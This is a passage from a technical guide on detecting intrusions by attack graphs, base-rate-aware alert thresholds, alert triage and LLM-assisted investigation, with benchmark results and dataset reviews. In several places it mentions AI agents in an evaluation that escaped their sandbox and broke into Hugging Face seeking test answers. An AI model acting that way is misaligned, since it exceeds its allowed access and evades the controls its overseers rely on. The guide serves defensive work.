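The severity s is 2 for low, 6 for medium, 8 for high and 10 for critical, or 1 if the stage is absent. In the earlier example, a web server saved and ran a program that read a database password and sent data to an outside address. Running the program is critical, contacting an untrusted address is low, reading a sensitive file is medium, and sending data out after that read is high. The score is 10^1.1 × 2^1.2 × 6^1.4 × 8^1.6, or about 9,900. Without the password read, the outgoing data would not count as a leak and the score would fall to about 29.

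Milajerdi and colleagues first tested HOLMES on nine attacks that DARPA's testers had staged on seven machines. The lowest-scoring attack got 608 and the highest-scoring harmless activity got 338, so a threshold between them separated all the attacks from the harmless activity. But the researchers chose that threshold after seeing the scores. They then ran a two-week live test with a threshold of 1,378 set in advance, without knowing which attacks to expect. They found no missed attacks. Some false alarms came from administrators who connected from untrusted addresses. A further two weeks of harmless activity produced no false alarms.

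The weakest attack in the first test, which stopped before doing any harm, scored below the live threshold. HOLMES may therefore detect an intrusion only after several stages. To prevent the false alarms caused by administrators, Milajerdi and colleagues suggest no longer treating programs started after an authenticated login as untrusted. That would also help an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

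The rules cover new malware well because they don't depend on file names or particular system calls, but they need lists of trusted addresses, sensitive files and suspicious commands. The agents that broke into Hugging Face sent commands through the company's own public site, which would probably have been on the list of trusted addresses. HOLMES may also split one intrusion into several low-scoring graphs if the intruder enters at several points and no recorded event connects them.

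### Mapping telemetry to techniques

HOLMES recognizes only steps that someone has written a rule for. In *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026) used language models instead of rules to identify techniques. They ran 347 tests from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small simulated attacks, and recorded an average of more than 62,000 log lines per test. Their program reduced each recording to a graph of processes and commands, and a model used the graph to name the five most likely techniques. The table shows how often the correct answer was among the five. A sub-technique is a more specific variant of a technique.

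| Model | Correct technique | Correct sub-technique |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, run locally | 66.57% | 46.26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, run in the cloud | 90.91% | 74.76% |

The best local model left the correct technique out of its five answers in a third of the tests, and the cloud model did so in about one in 11. If errors were independent, the cloud model would include the correct technique for every step of a five-step intrusion 62% of the time, and the local model 13% of the time. A defender may still have to use a local model, because the logs can contain passwords and show which defenses failed.

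The local model identified techniques about as well when an attack failed (69%) as when it succeeded (64%), which is useful against agents that fail and try again. For sub-techniques, its success rate fell from 60% to 31%. Reducing the logs was essential. With raw logs, the model found the correct technique in only 16% of all tests, mainly because more than half of the recordings were too long for it.

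These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Lupinacci and colleagues assume that another detector has already found the time period of the attack, and each test has only one correct technique. The results don't show how often a model would label harmless activity as an attack.

With the network records that Hans and colleagues used, the model recognized lateral movement more reliably than persistence (keeping access) or the removal of data. A label such as "remote login" matches many steps on an attack graph, so placing an alert on the graph also requires the alert's source, destination and account.

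### Counting routes and steps

If an intrusion has five stages and an agent can choose from four options at each, there are 1,024 (4^5) possible routes but only 20 (5 × 4) different steps. Adding a fifth option at every stage raises the number of routes to 3,125 and the number of steps to 25.

A rule for one complete route detects only one of the 1,024 routes and fails if the agent changes a single step. A rule for one step detects the 256 routes that include it. Four rules, one for each option at a stage, detect all 1,024 routes, and if a stage has only one option, one rule is enough. These rules can detect intrusions even when the commands and their order are new, provided that the rules still match the steps.

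This calculation assumes that every intruder goes through all five stages and that the defender knows all the options at each one. An agent that discovers a new option at a stage can avoid the four rules for that stage, so covering two or three stages would be safer.

### Finding the steps that every route needs

A set of steps is a cut if every route to the goal uses at least one of them. In the four-machine network, step A is a cut by itself, and so is step G. Steps C and F together also form a cut, because the intruder has to read the database password in one of two places.

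A program can test whether a set of steps is a cut by deleting them from the graph and checking whether the intruder can still reach the goal. It can find a small cut by starting with every step that telemetry records and dropping steps one at a time, keeping a step only if dropping it would leave some route uncovered. The result contains no unnecessary steps, though a smaller cut may exist. Longstaff and Wing describe a proof that finding the smallest cut is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) gives a faster approximate method with a guarantee on how far its answer can be from the best one.

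Sometimes even all the recorded steps together do not form a cut, which means at least one route consists entirely of steps missing from the telemetry. No rule can cover that route, so the defender has to add telemetry or close it.

In other cases a cut exists but is hard to use. If the routes have little in common, the defender may need dozens of rules. A step that every route needs may be as routine as the database login, so its rule has to consider the account, program and time. Cuts can also change with the intruder's starting point and goal. If a phishing email gives an intruder control of the workstation, A is no longer a cut but G still is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for test answers, which a defender might not have listed among its valuable data.

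Attack graphs can also help defenders decide where to put sensors. Sheyner and colleagues assigned each step an arbitrary chance of detection and assumed that the intruder would take the route least likely to be detected. This is a reasonable worst case for an agent that adapts. In their example with two target machines, the intruder had a 20% chance of reaching the second machine undetected. Monitoring the connection between the machines reduced this to 2.5%, while a sensor on the second machine reduced it only to 16%. The monitored connection carried a remote login, which they had assigned a 95% chance of detection.

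### Flaws that nobody has found yet

The main objection to these graphs is that they are built from scans, which find only known flaws. If an agent discovers a new flaw in the workstation's login service, the graph has no step for exploiting it, so an alert about it matches nothing in the graph. This objection is stronger now that agents look for new flaws themselves, a skill OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

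A defender can instead model privileges and reachability, and assume that any service may have a flaw. In the example, rule 1 then applies to every machine the intruder can reach. This adds two steps to the graph: exploiting the workstation's login service and exploiting the database server directly. A is still a cut, because only the web server is reachable from the internet. G is no longer a cut, because the intruder may not need to log in to the database, so the defender would also have to watch for direct exploitation of the database server.

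MulVAL can run a limited version of this analysis by adding hypothetical flaws to the graph. For a network of 1,000 machines and 20 programs, Ou and colleagues tested a flaw in each program in 12 seconds and flaws in every pair of programs in 273 seconds. There are 20 single programs to test and 190 pairs, and there would be 1,140 groups of three.

A related measure, k-zero-day safety, is the smallest number of different unknown flaws that an intruder would need to reach a goal. In the example, k is 0 because the known flaws are enough. Fixing both flaws raises k to 1, since an intruder who finds a new flaw in the web server can still use the stored passwords to reach the workstation and then the database. Also removing the workstation password from the web server raises k to 2, because the intruder then needs another flaw to take over the file server or workstation. A higher k also gives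 the defender more chances to detect the intrusion, because the intruder must exploit more flaws and each exploit, even a new one, can have familiar effects.

An attack graph becomes much larger when many machines can reach each other. If each of 1,000 machines can reach all the others, the graph has 999,000 possible moves from one machine to another. Ou and colleagues suggest treating similar machines as one, which could reduce 12,000 machines to 12 groups, but they did not establish when this is safe. A graph with so many moves is also less useful for connecting alerts, because almost any two alerts lie on some route. Limiting which machines can reach each other reduces both problems and gives the intruder fewer options.

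Coverage is still incomplete because the reachability data may be wrong. A graph that treated OpenAI's sandbox as perfectly isolated would have contained no route to Hugging Face. Builders should assume that firewalls and sandboxes may fail too. They should also raise an alert whenever telemetry records a connection that the graph rules out, because either the graph is wrong or somebody has found a new route.

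## Setting alert thresholds and triaging alerts when intrusions are rare

All the methods described so far produce scores or matches, and a defender has to decide which scores or matches should become alerts. This is hard because intrusions are rare. The base rate, the share of examined items that belong to an intrusion, can be below one in a million. When it is that low, even a detector with a very low false positive rate raises mostly false alerts.

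### Precision at a low base rate

Suppose a detector examines N items, and a share b of them belongs to an intrusion. With recall r and false positive rate f, it raises N × b × r true alerts and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

Precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

This is Bayes' rule, in the same form as the earlier calculation for a single machine. It is often easier to use as a ratio:

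True alerts / false alerts = b / (1 − b) × r / f

The detector affects the ratio of true to false alerts only through r / f, its recall divided by its false positive rate. If there are 50,000 harmless items for every malicious one, r / f must reach 50,000 before true alerts are as common as false ones. Recall can't exceed 100%, so this requires a false positive rate of at most 1 in 50,000.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this rule to a small installation with a few dozen computers, which might produce a million audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate was 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector would flag 20 malicious records and about 10 harmless ones each day, so about a third of its alerts would be false. With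 a more realistic recall of 70%, about 42% would be false.

Even when the number of false alarms is limited, almost all alarms can be false. Axelsson treated each group of ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. If the staff accept 100 false alarms a day, the false positive rate can rise to 1 in 1,000, but then at most 2 of the 102 alarms are true. He expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that rate. He based this on studies of people who operate power stations, paper mills and ships. The studies suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time, but nobody had yet tested this for intrusion detection.

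Axelsson also compared his target with published test results. Several detectors had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close.

### A network of 2,000 machines

Modern networks can have much lower base rates. A detector that scores each of 2,000 machines every 15 minutes would examine 192,000 windows a day, or about 70 million a year. If the year's only intrusion appears in 40 of those windows, the base rate is about 1 in 1.75 million, roughly 35 times lower than Axelsson's.

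With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector raises 36 true alerts and about 70,000 false ones a year. Its precision is 0.05%, so about one alert in 1,950 is true. Perfect recall would add only four true alerts a year, while halving the false positive rate would remove 35,000 false ones.

Suppose a second check examines every alert and keeps 95% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. About 34 true and 700 false alerts remain, so precision rises to about 4.7%, and the team receives two alerts a day instead of 192. The detector multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 900 (90% / 0.1%), and the check multiplies them by another 95 (95% / 1%).

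These factors multiply only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. Suppose both use a baseline of normal activity, and both flag a new version of the backup software as unusual. The second check might keep only 1% of ordinary harmless windows but 20% of the harmless windows that the detector has already flagged.

| Arrangement | True alerts a year | False alerts a year | Precision |
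|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 36 | 70,080 | 0.05% |
| Second check keeps 1% of false alerts | 34 | 701 | 4.7% |
| Second check keeps 20% of false alerts | 34 | 14,016 | 0.24% |

A builder should therefore test the second check on the detector's false alerts, not on randomly chosen activity. The second check also helps more if it uses different evidence from the detector, such as a record of approved software updates. A decoy also provides different evidence, since normal software changes rarely cause anyone to touch it.

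### Counting intrusions instead of windows

All 36 true alerts in this example come from one intrusion, and a single alert may be enough to expose it, so the team can accept much lower recall over windows. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces recall to 10% and the false positive rate to 0.001%. After the second check, about four true and seven false alerts remain each year, a precision of 35%. If the 40 windows were independent, there would be about a 98% chance of at least one passing both checks.

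This calculation is optimistic in two ways. A detector may not be able to cut false alerts a hundredfold while keeping a ninth of its recall, because that depends on how far apart it scores malicious and harmless windows. The windows of one intrusion also resemble each other, so a detector that misses one window is likely to miss others.

A strict threshold also delays detection. If the 40 windows are consecutive on one machine, the first alert comes after about ten windows on average, or two and a half hours, at 10% recall, but usually in the first window at 90% recall. This delay matters more against agents as fast as those at Hugging Face.

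Precision also changes when a team groups alerts into cases. Suppose the team combines all alerts from one machine on one day, so that 192 false alerts a day become 50 false cases, and the year's 36 true alerts become one true case. Precision falls from 0.05% to about 0.005%, because only one of the year's more than 18,000 cases is true. The team is still better off, because analysts open about a quarter as many items. Precision figures for two systems are comparable only if both count the same thing.

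### How many alerts teams receive

Field reports describe far more alerts than people can read. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) cites a study by the security company FireEye in which most organizations received 17,000 alerts a week. More than 51% of the alerts were false, and staff properly investigated only 4%. In other studies cited in the paper, investigating one alert took 10 to 40 minutes. At 20 minutes each, investigating all 17,000 would take more than 140 full-time analysts.

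*Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) reports that analysts spend more than half of their time reviewing false alerts. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites much lower precision at a real security operations center, where only 0.01% of network alerts were associated with true attacks. The gap between this figure and FireEye's probably reflects different definitions as well as different networks. For example, an alert about a failed attack isn't false, but it doesn't reveal an intrusion.

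Research detectors have the same problem when they are scored on individual nodes in a provenance graph. In *From Alerts to Intelligence*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the average precision of two recent detectors on DARPA's 2018 data at 0.4% for MAGIC and 0.6% for Flash. The stricter ORTHRUS reached 32%. By their count, one of these datasets has fewer than 50 malicious nodes among more than 800,000. At that base rate, a false positive rate of 1% would limit precision to about 0.6% even with perfect recall.

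### Setting a threshold from an alert budget

An alert budget is the number of alerts a team can examine in a day. Three analysts who each spend six hours a day on alerts, at 20 minutes per alert, have a budget of 54. For a detector that scores 192,000 windows a day, this allows a false positive rate of about 0.028%. A builder can find the matching threshold as follows:

1. Run the detector on two weeks of recent activity that it did not learn from and that contains no known intrusion. This gives about 2.7 million scores.
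2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Set the threshold at the 756th score, because 14 days at 54 alerts a day is 756 alerts.
4. Count the alerts on each day separately. If a software update produced 300 alerts on one day, raise the threshold or group those alerts into one case.

A second check lets the first detector raise more alerts. If the check removes 99% of false alerts, the detector can raise 5,400 false alerts a day and still leave only 54 for the analysts. The detector can therefore use a lower threshold, which usually increases recall, as long as the check can process that many alerts.

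Strict thresholds are hard to estimate because they depend on few examples. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, two weeks of data contain only about 27 false alerts, and chance could easily change that number by a fifth. The data might also include an undiscovered intrusion, which would push the threshold up.

A team could instead examine the 54 highest-scoring windows each day. This keeps the workload constant, but a true alert can fall outside the top 54 on a day when a software update produces many high scores. It also takes up analysts' time on quiet days, when there may be nothing worth examining. A fixed threshold with a queue that carries over to the next day avoids both problems, but it delays some reviews on busy days.

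One threshold may not suit every type of event. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents ANCHOR, which, like KAIROS, scores interactions by prediction error. During normal operation, the median error was about 0.08 for reading a file and 6.48 for receiving network data. A single threshold can therefore miss an unusual read while flagging ordinary network traffic. ANCHOR sets a separate threshold for each type of interaction, equal to the average error plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

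On the 2018 CADETS data, ANCHOR flagged all four attack windows and none of the 177 harmless ones. When Zheng and colleagues replaced ANCHOR's separate thresholds for each type with a single one and used a simpler measure of rarity, it flagged 124 harmless windows. In the same study, KAIROS flagged only one harmless window without separate thresholds, so their benefit depends heavily on the underlying model.

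### If agents attack more often

AI agents could raise the base rate of intrusions by making them cheaper to carry out. The table shows the same two checks for the 2,000-machine network, assuming each intrusion touches 40 windows.

| Intrusions a year | Precision of the detector alone | Precision after the second check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 4.7% |
| 12 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 52 | 2.6% | 72% |

If intrusions happened weekly, most alerts that reach an analyst would be true, even with the same detector. Axelsson doubted this would happen, because he expected audit data to grow faster than attacks. He also pointed out that an installation with enough intrusions to change the calculation would have a serious problem.

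More frequent attacks may not raise precision this much. Most of the additional attacks could be failed attempts, which would fill the queue with accurate but unimportant alerts. Organizations are also starting to run their own agents, whose activity is often new and can look suspicious, so false alerts could increase. A single agent intrusion might appear in hundreds of windows if the agent works on many machines at once. That would raise precision measured per window, but the team would still have only one intrusion to find.

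### Ranking alerts by the rarity of their causes

Triage means deciding which alerts to investigate and which to close, so it can act as the second check. Hassan and colleagues' NODOZE system triages alerts by checking whether the events before and after each one are rare in the organization.

In one of their examples, two programs triggered alerts by making an unusual connection to another machine. One was malware that an employee had downloaded, and the other was a diagnostic tool that technical support had run. The alerts looked similar by themselves, but the malware's later activity included a print service starting a program that read and wrote many files, which had never happened before in the organization. The support tool ran only common diagnostic commands.

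For each alert, NODOZE traces the provenance graph backward to possible causes and forward to effects. It uses counts from all machines to estimate how often each event on a path follows from its source, then combines these estimates along the path. A simplified version multiplies them, so a path whose three events have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.36. If the last two probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02 instead, the path scores 0.0001 and ranks higher because it is rarer, even though both paths start with the same event. Like the sequence scores described earlier, this score must be corrected for length.

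Like DeepLog, NODOZE removes variable details, such as process numbers and user names in file paths, before counting events. It also counts an event at most once per machine per day, so an agent can't make an action look common just by repeating it on one machine.

Hassan and colleagues tested NODOZE on 191 machines that employees at a research company used every day. A commercial detector raised 364 alerts over five days. Fifty were true alerts from 10 multi-step attacks and 40 malware samples that the researchers ran, and the other 314 were false. With a threshold that kept every true alert, NODOZE removed 84% of the false ones. About 50 false alerts remained, so precision rose from 14% to 50%. The researchers estimated that this would save about 90 hours of work a week.

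The starting precision of 14% was high because the researchers had staged so many attacks. NODOZE improved the odds that an alert was true by a factor of about six, compared with 95 for the hypothetical second check above. In the 2,000-machine network, the same performance would leave about 11,000 false alerts a year and a precision of 0.3%. The researchers also already knew which alerts were true when they chose a threshold that kept all the true ones. Still, they measured the improvement on a real detector's alerts, so it already accounts for mistakes that the detector and NODOZE share.

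NODOZE also reduced the graphs analysts had to investigate. For the ten staged multi-step attacks, it cut graphs of 848 to 8,323 nodes down to between 8 and 23 nodes while keeping most or all of the attack. In a staged data theft, a script triggered false alerts to delay the analyst, but NODOZE still ranked the real alert first. It processed 95% of alerts in less than 200 seconds each, including the time to build the graph. At that speed, one machine could handle a few hundred alerts a day, but 5,400 alerts at 200 seconds each would take 300 hours of computing.

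The method should work fairly well against improvised paths, because a chain an agent has just invented is likely to be rare. It works less well when harmless activity is also new, such as activity from an administration tool in its first week of use or from the organization's own agents.

### Language models as a second check

A language model, such as the one Hugging Face uses for triage, can interpret an alert in a way that counts can't, because it has general knowledge of attack tools and techniques. But it lacks information about what is normal in a particular network. While building a detector called SHIELD, Sun and colleagues found that models tended to label uncommon but normal behavior as malicious, and that they missed a known attack tool that the attackers had given a random-looking name.

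Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error directly in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios: 25 that they recorded in a laboratory and 26 from OpTC, a large public dataset from DARPA. In the triage task, a model reads the logs around an alert and decides whether the alert is a real attack. Five of the harmless OpTC scenarios are false alerts from Velox, the simple provenance detector described earlier. The model judges each 400-line section of a log separately.

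| Model | Laboratory attacks recognized | Harmless laboratory sections flagged | Harmless OpTC sections flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 21 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 24 of 145 (17%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 | 115 of 145 (79%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 | 116 of 145 (80%) |

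Every model recognized all five OpTC attacks, so they differed there only in false positives. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have removed just a fifth of the harmless sections. Even a false positive rate of 8% per section may understate the errors in triage, because one flagged section is enough to confirm an alert. The harmless OpTC scenarios had between 3 and 28 sections. If errors were independent, a model with an 8% rate would wrongly confirm about 70% of false alerts with 14 or 15 sections. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

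Anand and colleagues examined the false positives that at least four models shared, a total of 19 across the four tasks. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". In 17, the models cited the sequence of events in their explanations. A model can mistake a sequence for an attack chain even when a harmless program runs it every day. Four of the 19 were hard to judge without knowing the organization's policies, because they involved actions such as disabling integrity checks.

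Most errors were not widely shared. Only one or two models made each of 350 other false positives, so requiring several models to agree could remove many false alerts. It would also lower recall on tasks where the models already miss a lot. On the OpTC lateral movement task, for example, the best model found only 7 of 19 malicious connections. Changing the prompt has less predictable effects. A more detailed version improved Llama 4's overall triage results but made Gemini 2.5 Flash's worse.

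*HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the harder task of finding the malicious items themselves, using nine sets of host logs. For each attack, it takes the events during the attack and the same length of time before and after. A model picks out strong evidence, a program adds connected events from the provenance graph, and the model then reconstructs the attack. The benchmark repeats this process and takes a majority vote. Three votes gave most of the improvement, and more added little.

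Average precision depended strongly on the data. On CADETS it fell from 84% for the 2018 attacks to 24% for those in 2019, and on THEIA from 78% to 7%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 kept false positives low, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 4.5% of harmless items on one dataset, which is far too many. Models that raise few false alarms can still miss most malicious items. GPT-4.1 had perfect precision on the 2018 THEIA data, but its Matthews correlation coefficient was only 0.25. When harmless items are this common, the coefficient is close to the square root of precision times recall, so its recall was only about 6%.

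HIDBench also makes the task easier than it is in practice, because its logs always cover a period around a known attack. A defender doesn't know when an attack happened and would have to search many periods without one. Sun and colleagues conclude that current models are better suited to triage and investigation than to primary detection.

### Giving models local knowledge and a memory

ANCHOR is designed to correct the models' lack of local knowledge. Zheng and colleagues examined reports from OCR-APT, an earlier system that used a model to write up suspicious parts of a provenance graph. The reports described routine FreeBSD tools such as vmstat, which shows memory use, as reconnaissance, and a daily check of installed packages as a possible attempt to remove traces.

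ANCHOR gives the model a description of how programs on the same machines normally behave, along with rules about high-risk actions. The model labels each piece of activity as likely benign, suspicious or highly suspicious. If the label is "suspicious", ANCHOR looks up every file, program and address involved. If any of them is missing from the baseline, ANCHOR upgrades the label to "highly suspicious". Otherwise, the model labels the activity again using the extra information. ANCHOR stores highly suspicious findings in a memory that the model uses when it examines later windows of activity.

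When both used the same language model, ANCHOR recovered 14 of 16 known attack indicators on the 2018 CADETS data, compared with 7 for OCR-APT. Without local baselines or memory, ANCHOR also recovered only 7, and the baselines accounted for most of the improvement. Processing a day of logs cost $0.67 on CADETS and $1.31 on THEIA, cheap enough to run ANCHOR daily. However, it assigned only 6 of the 16 indicators to the correct stage of the attack.

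ANCHOR's measures of report quality don't count the harmless activity in its reports, so we can't calculate what share of false alerts it would remove. Its upgrade rule could cause problems with newly installed software, which also has no record in the baseline. The detector also missed three of ten attack windows in the 2018 THEIA data. In two of them, the attackers had switched to different programs and files, so nothing rare linked those windows to the rest of the attack. Agents that change tools between steps could cause the same failure.

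### Investigating from a lead

Once triage confirms an alert, someone has to find out what else the intruder did. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang and colleagues give a model three leads, one from a real attack and two from ordinary activity. The model then searches the logs and writes a report that cites specific records. The benchmark's 370 cases come from 56 reconstructed attacks and seven versions of the available telemetry. Attack records make up less than 0.07% of the logs.

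The main test ran 11 models on 10 of the 56 attacks. On average, the models retrieved enough evidence to prove 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could support, but their reports cited enough to prove only 25.0%. Proving a finding often requires several records. One record might show that process 812 created a file, and another that process 812 was the web server. A report that cites only the first record doesn't prove that the web server created the file.

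The models added a lot to the original leads. With full telemetry, looking up the leads alone gave enough evidence for 16.4% of the actions, while MiniMax-M3 found enough for 59.0% and GPT-6-Astra for 80.3%.

Removing the network logs reduced average citation coverage only slightly, from 27.5% to 25.9% of the actions that had enough evidence in both versions. But the models' reports no longer proved 35.5% of the actions they had proved with full telemetry, and newly proved actions offset most of these losses. In nearly three quarters of the losses, the model had not retrieved the necessary records, and in the rest it had retrieved them but not cited them. One model searched for web logs that did not exist in that version and never found host records that would have proved the action. A responder who relied on such a report could miss a compromised machine even though the evidence was in the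 logs.

One real lead in three is also a far higher base rate than in a real alert queue. *CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reconstruct attacks in 450 cases without any starting lead, and reports that advanced systems still struggle. However, every case contains an attack, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can correctly report that nothing happened.

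### Closing correct alerts by mistake

Triage can also remove the alert that matters. Hassan and colleagues cite the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target, in which intruders stole 40 million card records. The company's detectors had raised many alerts, but similar alerts were so common that the security team classified them as false. When intrusions are rare, classifying any single alert as false would usually be correct. In the 2,000-machine network, an analyst who closed every alert from the first detector without reading it would be right 99.95% of the time and would miss every intrusion.

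The risk is greater when an alert has a plausible innocent explanation, as the June 27 port-sweep alert at OpenAI did. By Bayes' rule, an explanation should lower suspicion only if it fits the evidence better than an intrusion does. Knowing that the sweep came from a hacking evaluation didn't help distinguish the two, but the list of machines the agents probed might have. Before closing an alert, an analyst should work out which account, machines and times the innocent explanation predicts, and check a detail that an intruder would be unlikely to match.

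An analyst can also close many alerts at once with a single explanation. The second check in the worked example loses 5% of true alerts. If it judged all 36 independently, it would almost certainly keep at least one. But if an analyst wrongly decides that the account behind them belongs to an approved test, the team loses all 36. If the 5% is how often analysts make that mistake about a real intrusion, the team has a 5% chance of missing the intrusion entirely.

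Language models don't remove this risk. In AuditBench, they wrote fairly accurate explanations of the attacks they recognized, but they also gave specific and convincing reasons for their false positives. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is correct. The models also rely on names, so they could close a true alert if the malicious program has an ordinary name. AuditBench doesn't include attackers who try to mislead the model.

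ANCHOR's memory has a related weakness. It stores only highly suspicious findings, which keeps early mistakes from influencing later judgments but also prevents ANCHOR from combining several weak signs of an intrusion that the model dismissed separately. A system could instead keep closed alerts at a lower weight and reopen them when a new alert involves the same account or process, or lies on the same route in an attack graph. Some reopened alerts would be false, so they should count toward the alert budget.

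Checking a random sample of closed alerts is unlikely to reveal how often triage makes this mistake. In the worked example, the second check closes more than 69,000 alerts a year, and only about two of them are true. Defenders can learn more by staging intrusions and adding the resulting alerts to the queue without telling the analysts. If 95% of such alerts pass triage, a test with 100 of them can estimate that rate to within about four percentage points. The alerts should come from many different staged intrusions, because 100 alerts with the same innocent explanation would test only one decision.

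## Choosing datasets and measures for evaluation

Staged intrusions can test both a detector and the analysts who triage its alerts. Most researchers take them from public datasets. The oldest datasets in wide use come from evaluations that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA in 1998 and 1999. The laboratory simulated the network of a US Air Force base, generated artificial traffic and inserted attacks at known times, so it could count each detector's hits and false alarms.

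In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh argued that these counts were hard to interpret. The laboratory had not shown that its artificial traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that cause false alarms, so a low false alarm rate in the test was weak evidence of a low rate on a real network. McHugh also questioned the unit of counting. A detector that examines packets has many more chances to raise a false alarm than one that examines whole sessions, so their false alarm rates aren't comparable.

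*Analyzing the Usefulness of the DARPA OpTC Dataset in Cyber Threat Detection* (Anjum, Iqbal and Hamelin, 2021) notes that researchers still used KDD99, which derives from the 1998 evaluation, because it was thoroughly documented, although its attacks bear little resemblance to modern ones.

### What the public datasets contain

DARPA's later Transparent Computing program held exercises, called engagements, in which testers attacked machines running experimental recording systems. Engagement 3 was in April 2018 and engagement 5 in May 2019. Each dataset is named after the system that recorded it, and Zheng and colleagues list CADETS on FreeBSD, THEIA on Linux and ClearScope on Android. According to Cai and colleagues, the harmless activity relies heavily on repetitive scripts.

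The engagement 3 logs also have large gaps. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) found that the FiveDirections data give a command line for only 3.1% of processes and contain gaps of up to 8.5 days. CADETS has only 130 different command strings across nearly 225,000 processes, so a model can learn little about normal commands from it. The labels are incomplete too. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) compared the widely used ORTHRUS labels with DARPA's reports and found that the labels omit several documented attacks, including a phishing email in THEIA.

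OpTC (Operationally Transparent Cyber) came from a 2019 test of whether the program's technology could scale to 1,000 Windows machines. A script that opened websites from a fixed list produced much of the harmless activity. Testers carried out a different attack on each of the last three days, the last one through a malicious software update. According to FKIE-CAD's *OpTC*, an entry in a catalogue of security datasets, the release covers only 500 of the machines and comes with a written timeline instead of event labels. Anand and colleagues found that times in the timeline often differed by seconds from those in the logs.

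In *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC*, Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) found errors affecting 40% of OpTC's processes, mainly events attributed to the wrong process. They also found up to six machines that contacted the attackers' server but don't appear in the timeline. Their *Corrected version of the DARPA OpTC dataset* repairs some of the errors, and *OpTC dataset labels* provides independent labels for individual events.

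Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events* covers 58 days of real activity on the laboratory's internal network, including an exercise in which a red team of testers played the attacker. Only the logins have attack labels. The laboratory's later *Unified Host and Network Dataset* covers about 90 days but has no documented attacks.

| Dataset | How it was made | Length | Attacks | Malicious share | Main label fault |
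|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Computing, engagement 3 | Staged attacks, scripted harmless activity | Up to 12 days | Several per recorder, three in CADETS | 0.025% of CADETS nodes | Some documented attacks missing |
| Transparent Computing, engagement 5 | Staged attacks, scripted harmless activity | About 10 days | Varies, one labeled in THEIA | 0.004% of CADETS nodes | No public audit of the usual labels |
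| OpTC | Staged attacks, synthetic harmless activity | 6 to 9 days, depending on the count | Three | 0.0017% of events | Imprecise timeline, undocumented infected machines |
| Los Alamos, 2015 | Real users and a red team | 58 days | One exercise with 749 labeled events | 0.000045% of events | Labels for logins only |
| Los Alamos, 2018 | Real users | About 90 days | None documented | Unknown | No attack labels |

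The malicious shares aren't directly comparable because they count different things, such as nodes or events. In the part of OpTC that *OCR-APT* (2025) used, 0.024% of nodes were malicious, about 14 times the share of malicious events in the full dataset.

None of these datasets combines realistic harmless activity with well-labeled intrusions. A builder could measure recall on DARPA's data and false alarms on the Los Alamos data, but only for a detector that can use both. The 2015 Los Alamos data don't show which process started which, so most provenance detectors could make little use of them. For those detectors, a builder can better measure false alarms on the defender's own machines.

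Lanvin and Majorczyk's *DEDALE* is a newer alternative. It describes a stealthier attack, without password guessing or other noisy steps. Lanvin and Majorczyk also publish the scripts and configuration files, so other researchers can rebuild the environment and change the attack.

### The 2026 provenance dataset

Cai and colleagues presented their dataset at PRISM, a workshop held alongside the NDSS security conference in February 2026. The dataset is an early, small version of a larger project and is meant to address the old attack techniques and unclear labels in the DARPA data.

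An automated system called Aurora builds each attack from recent techniques by matching the effects of one action to the preconditions of the next, much as an attack graph does. The attack script supplies the labels. Files, processes and other items are labeled malicious only if they take part directly in the attack, so their neighbors aren't labeled malicious by association. The harmless activity came from volunteers and from a language-model agent that operated a computer.

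ProvAttack1 and ProvAttack2 are datasets with one attack each. Cai and colleagues ran eight existing detectors on them through PIDSMaker, using its default settings.

| Detector | ProvAttack1, malicious / harmless nodes flagged | ProvAttack2, malicious / harmless nodes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FLASH | 11 / 55,080 | 15 / 5,632 |
| MAGIC | 20 / 24,843 | 42 / 2,074 |
| NodLink | 1 / 9,219 | 13 / 1,306 |
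| ORTHRUS | 0 / 9 | 4 / 7 |
| ThreaTrace | 20 / 88,235 | 44 / 13,202 |
| KAIROS, R-CAID and Velox | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

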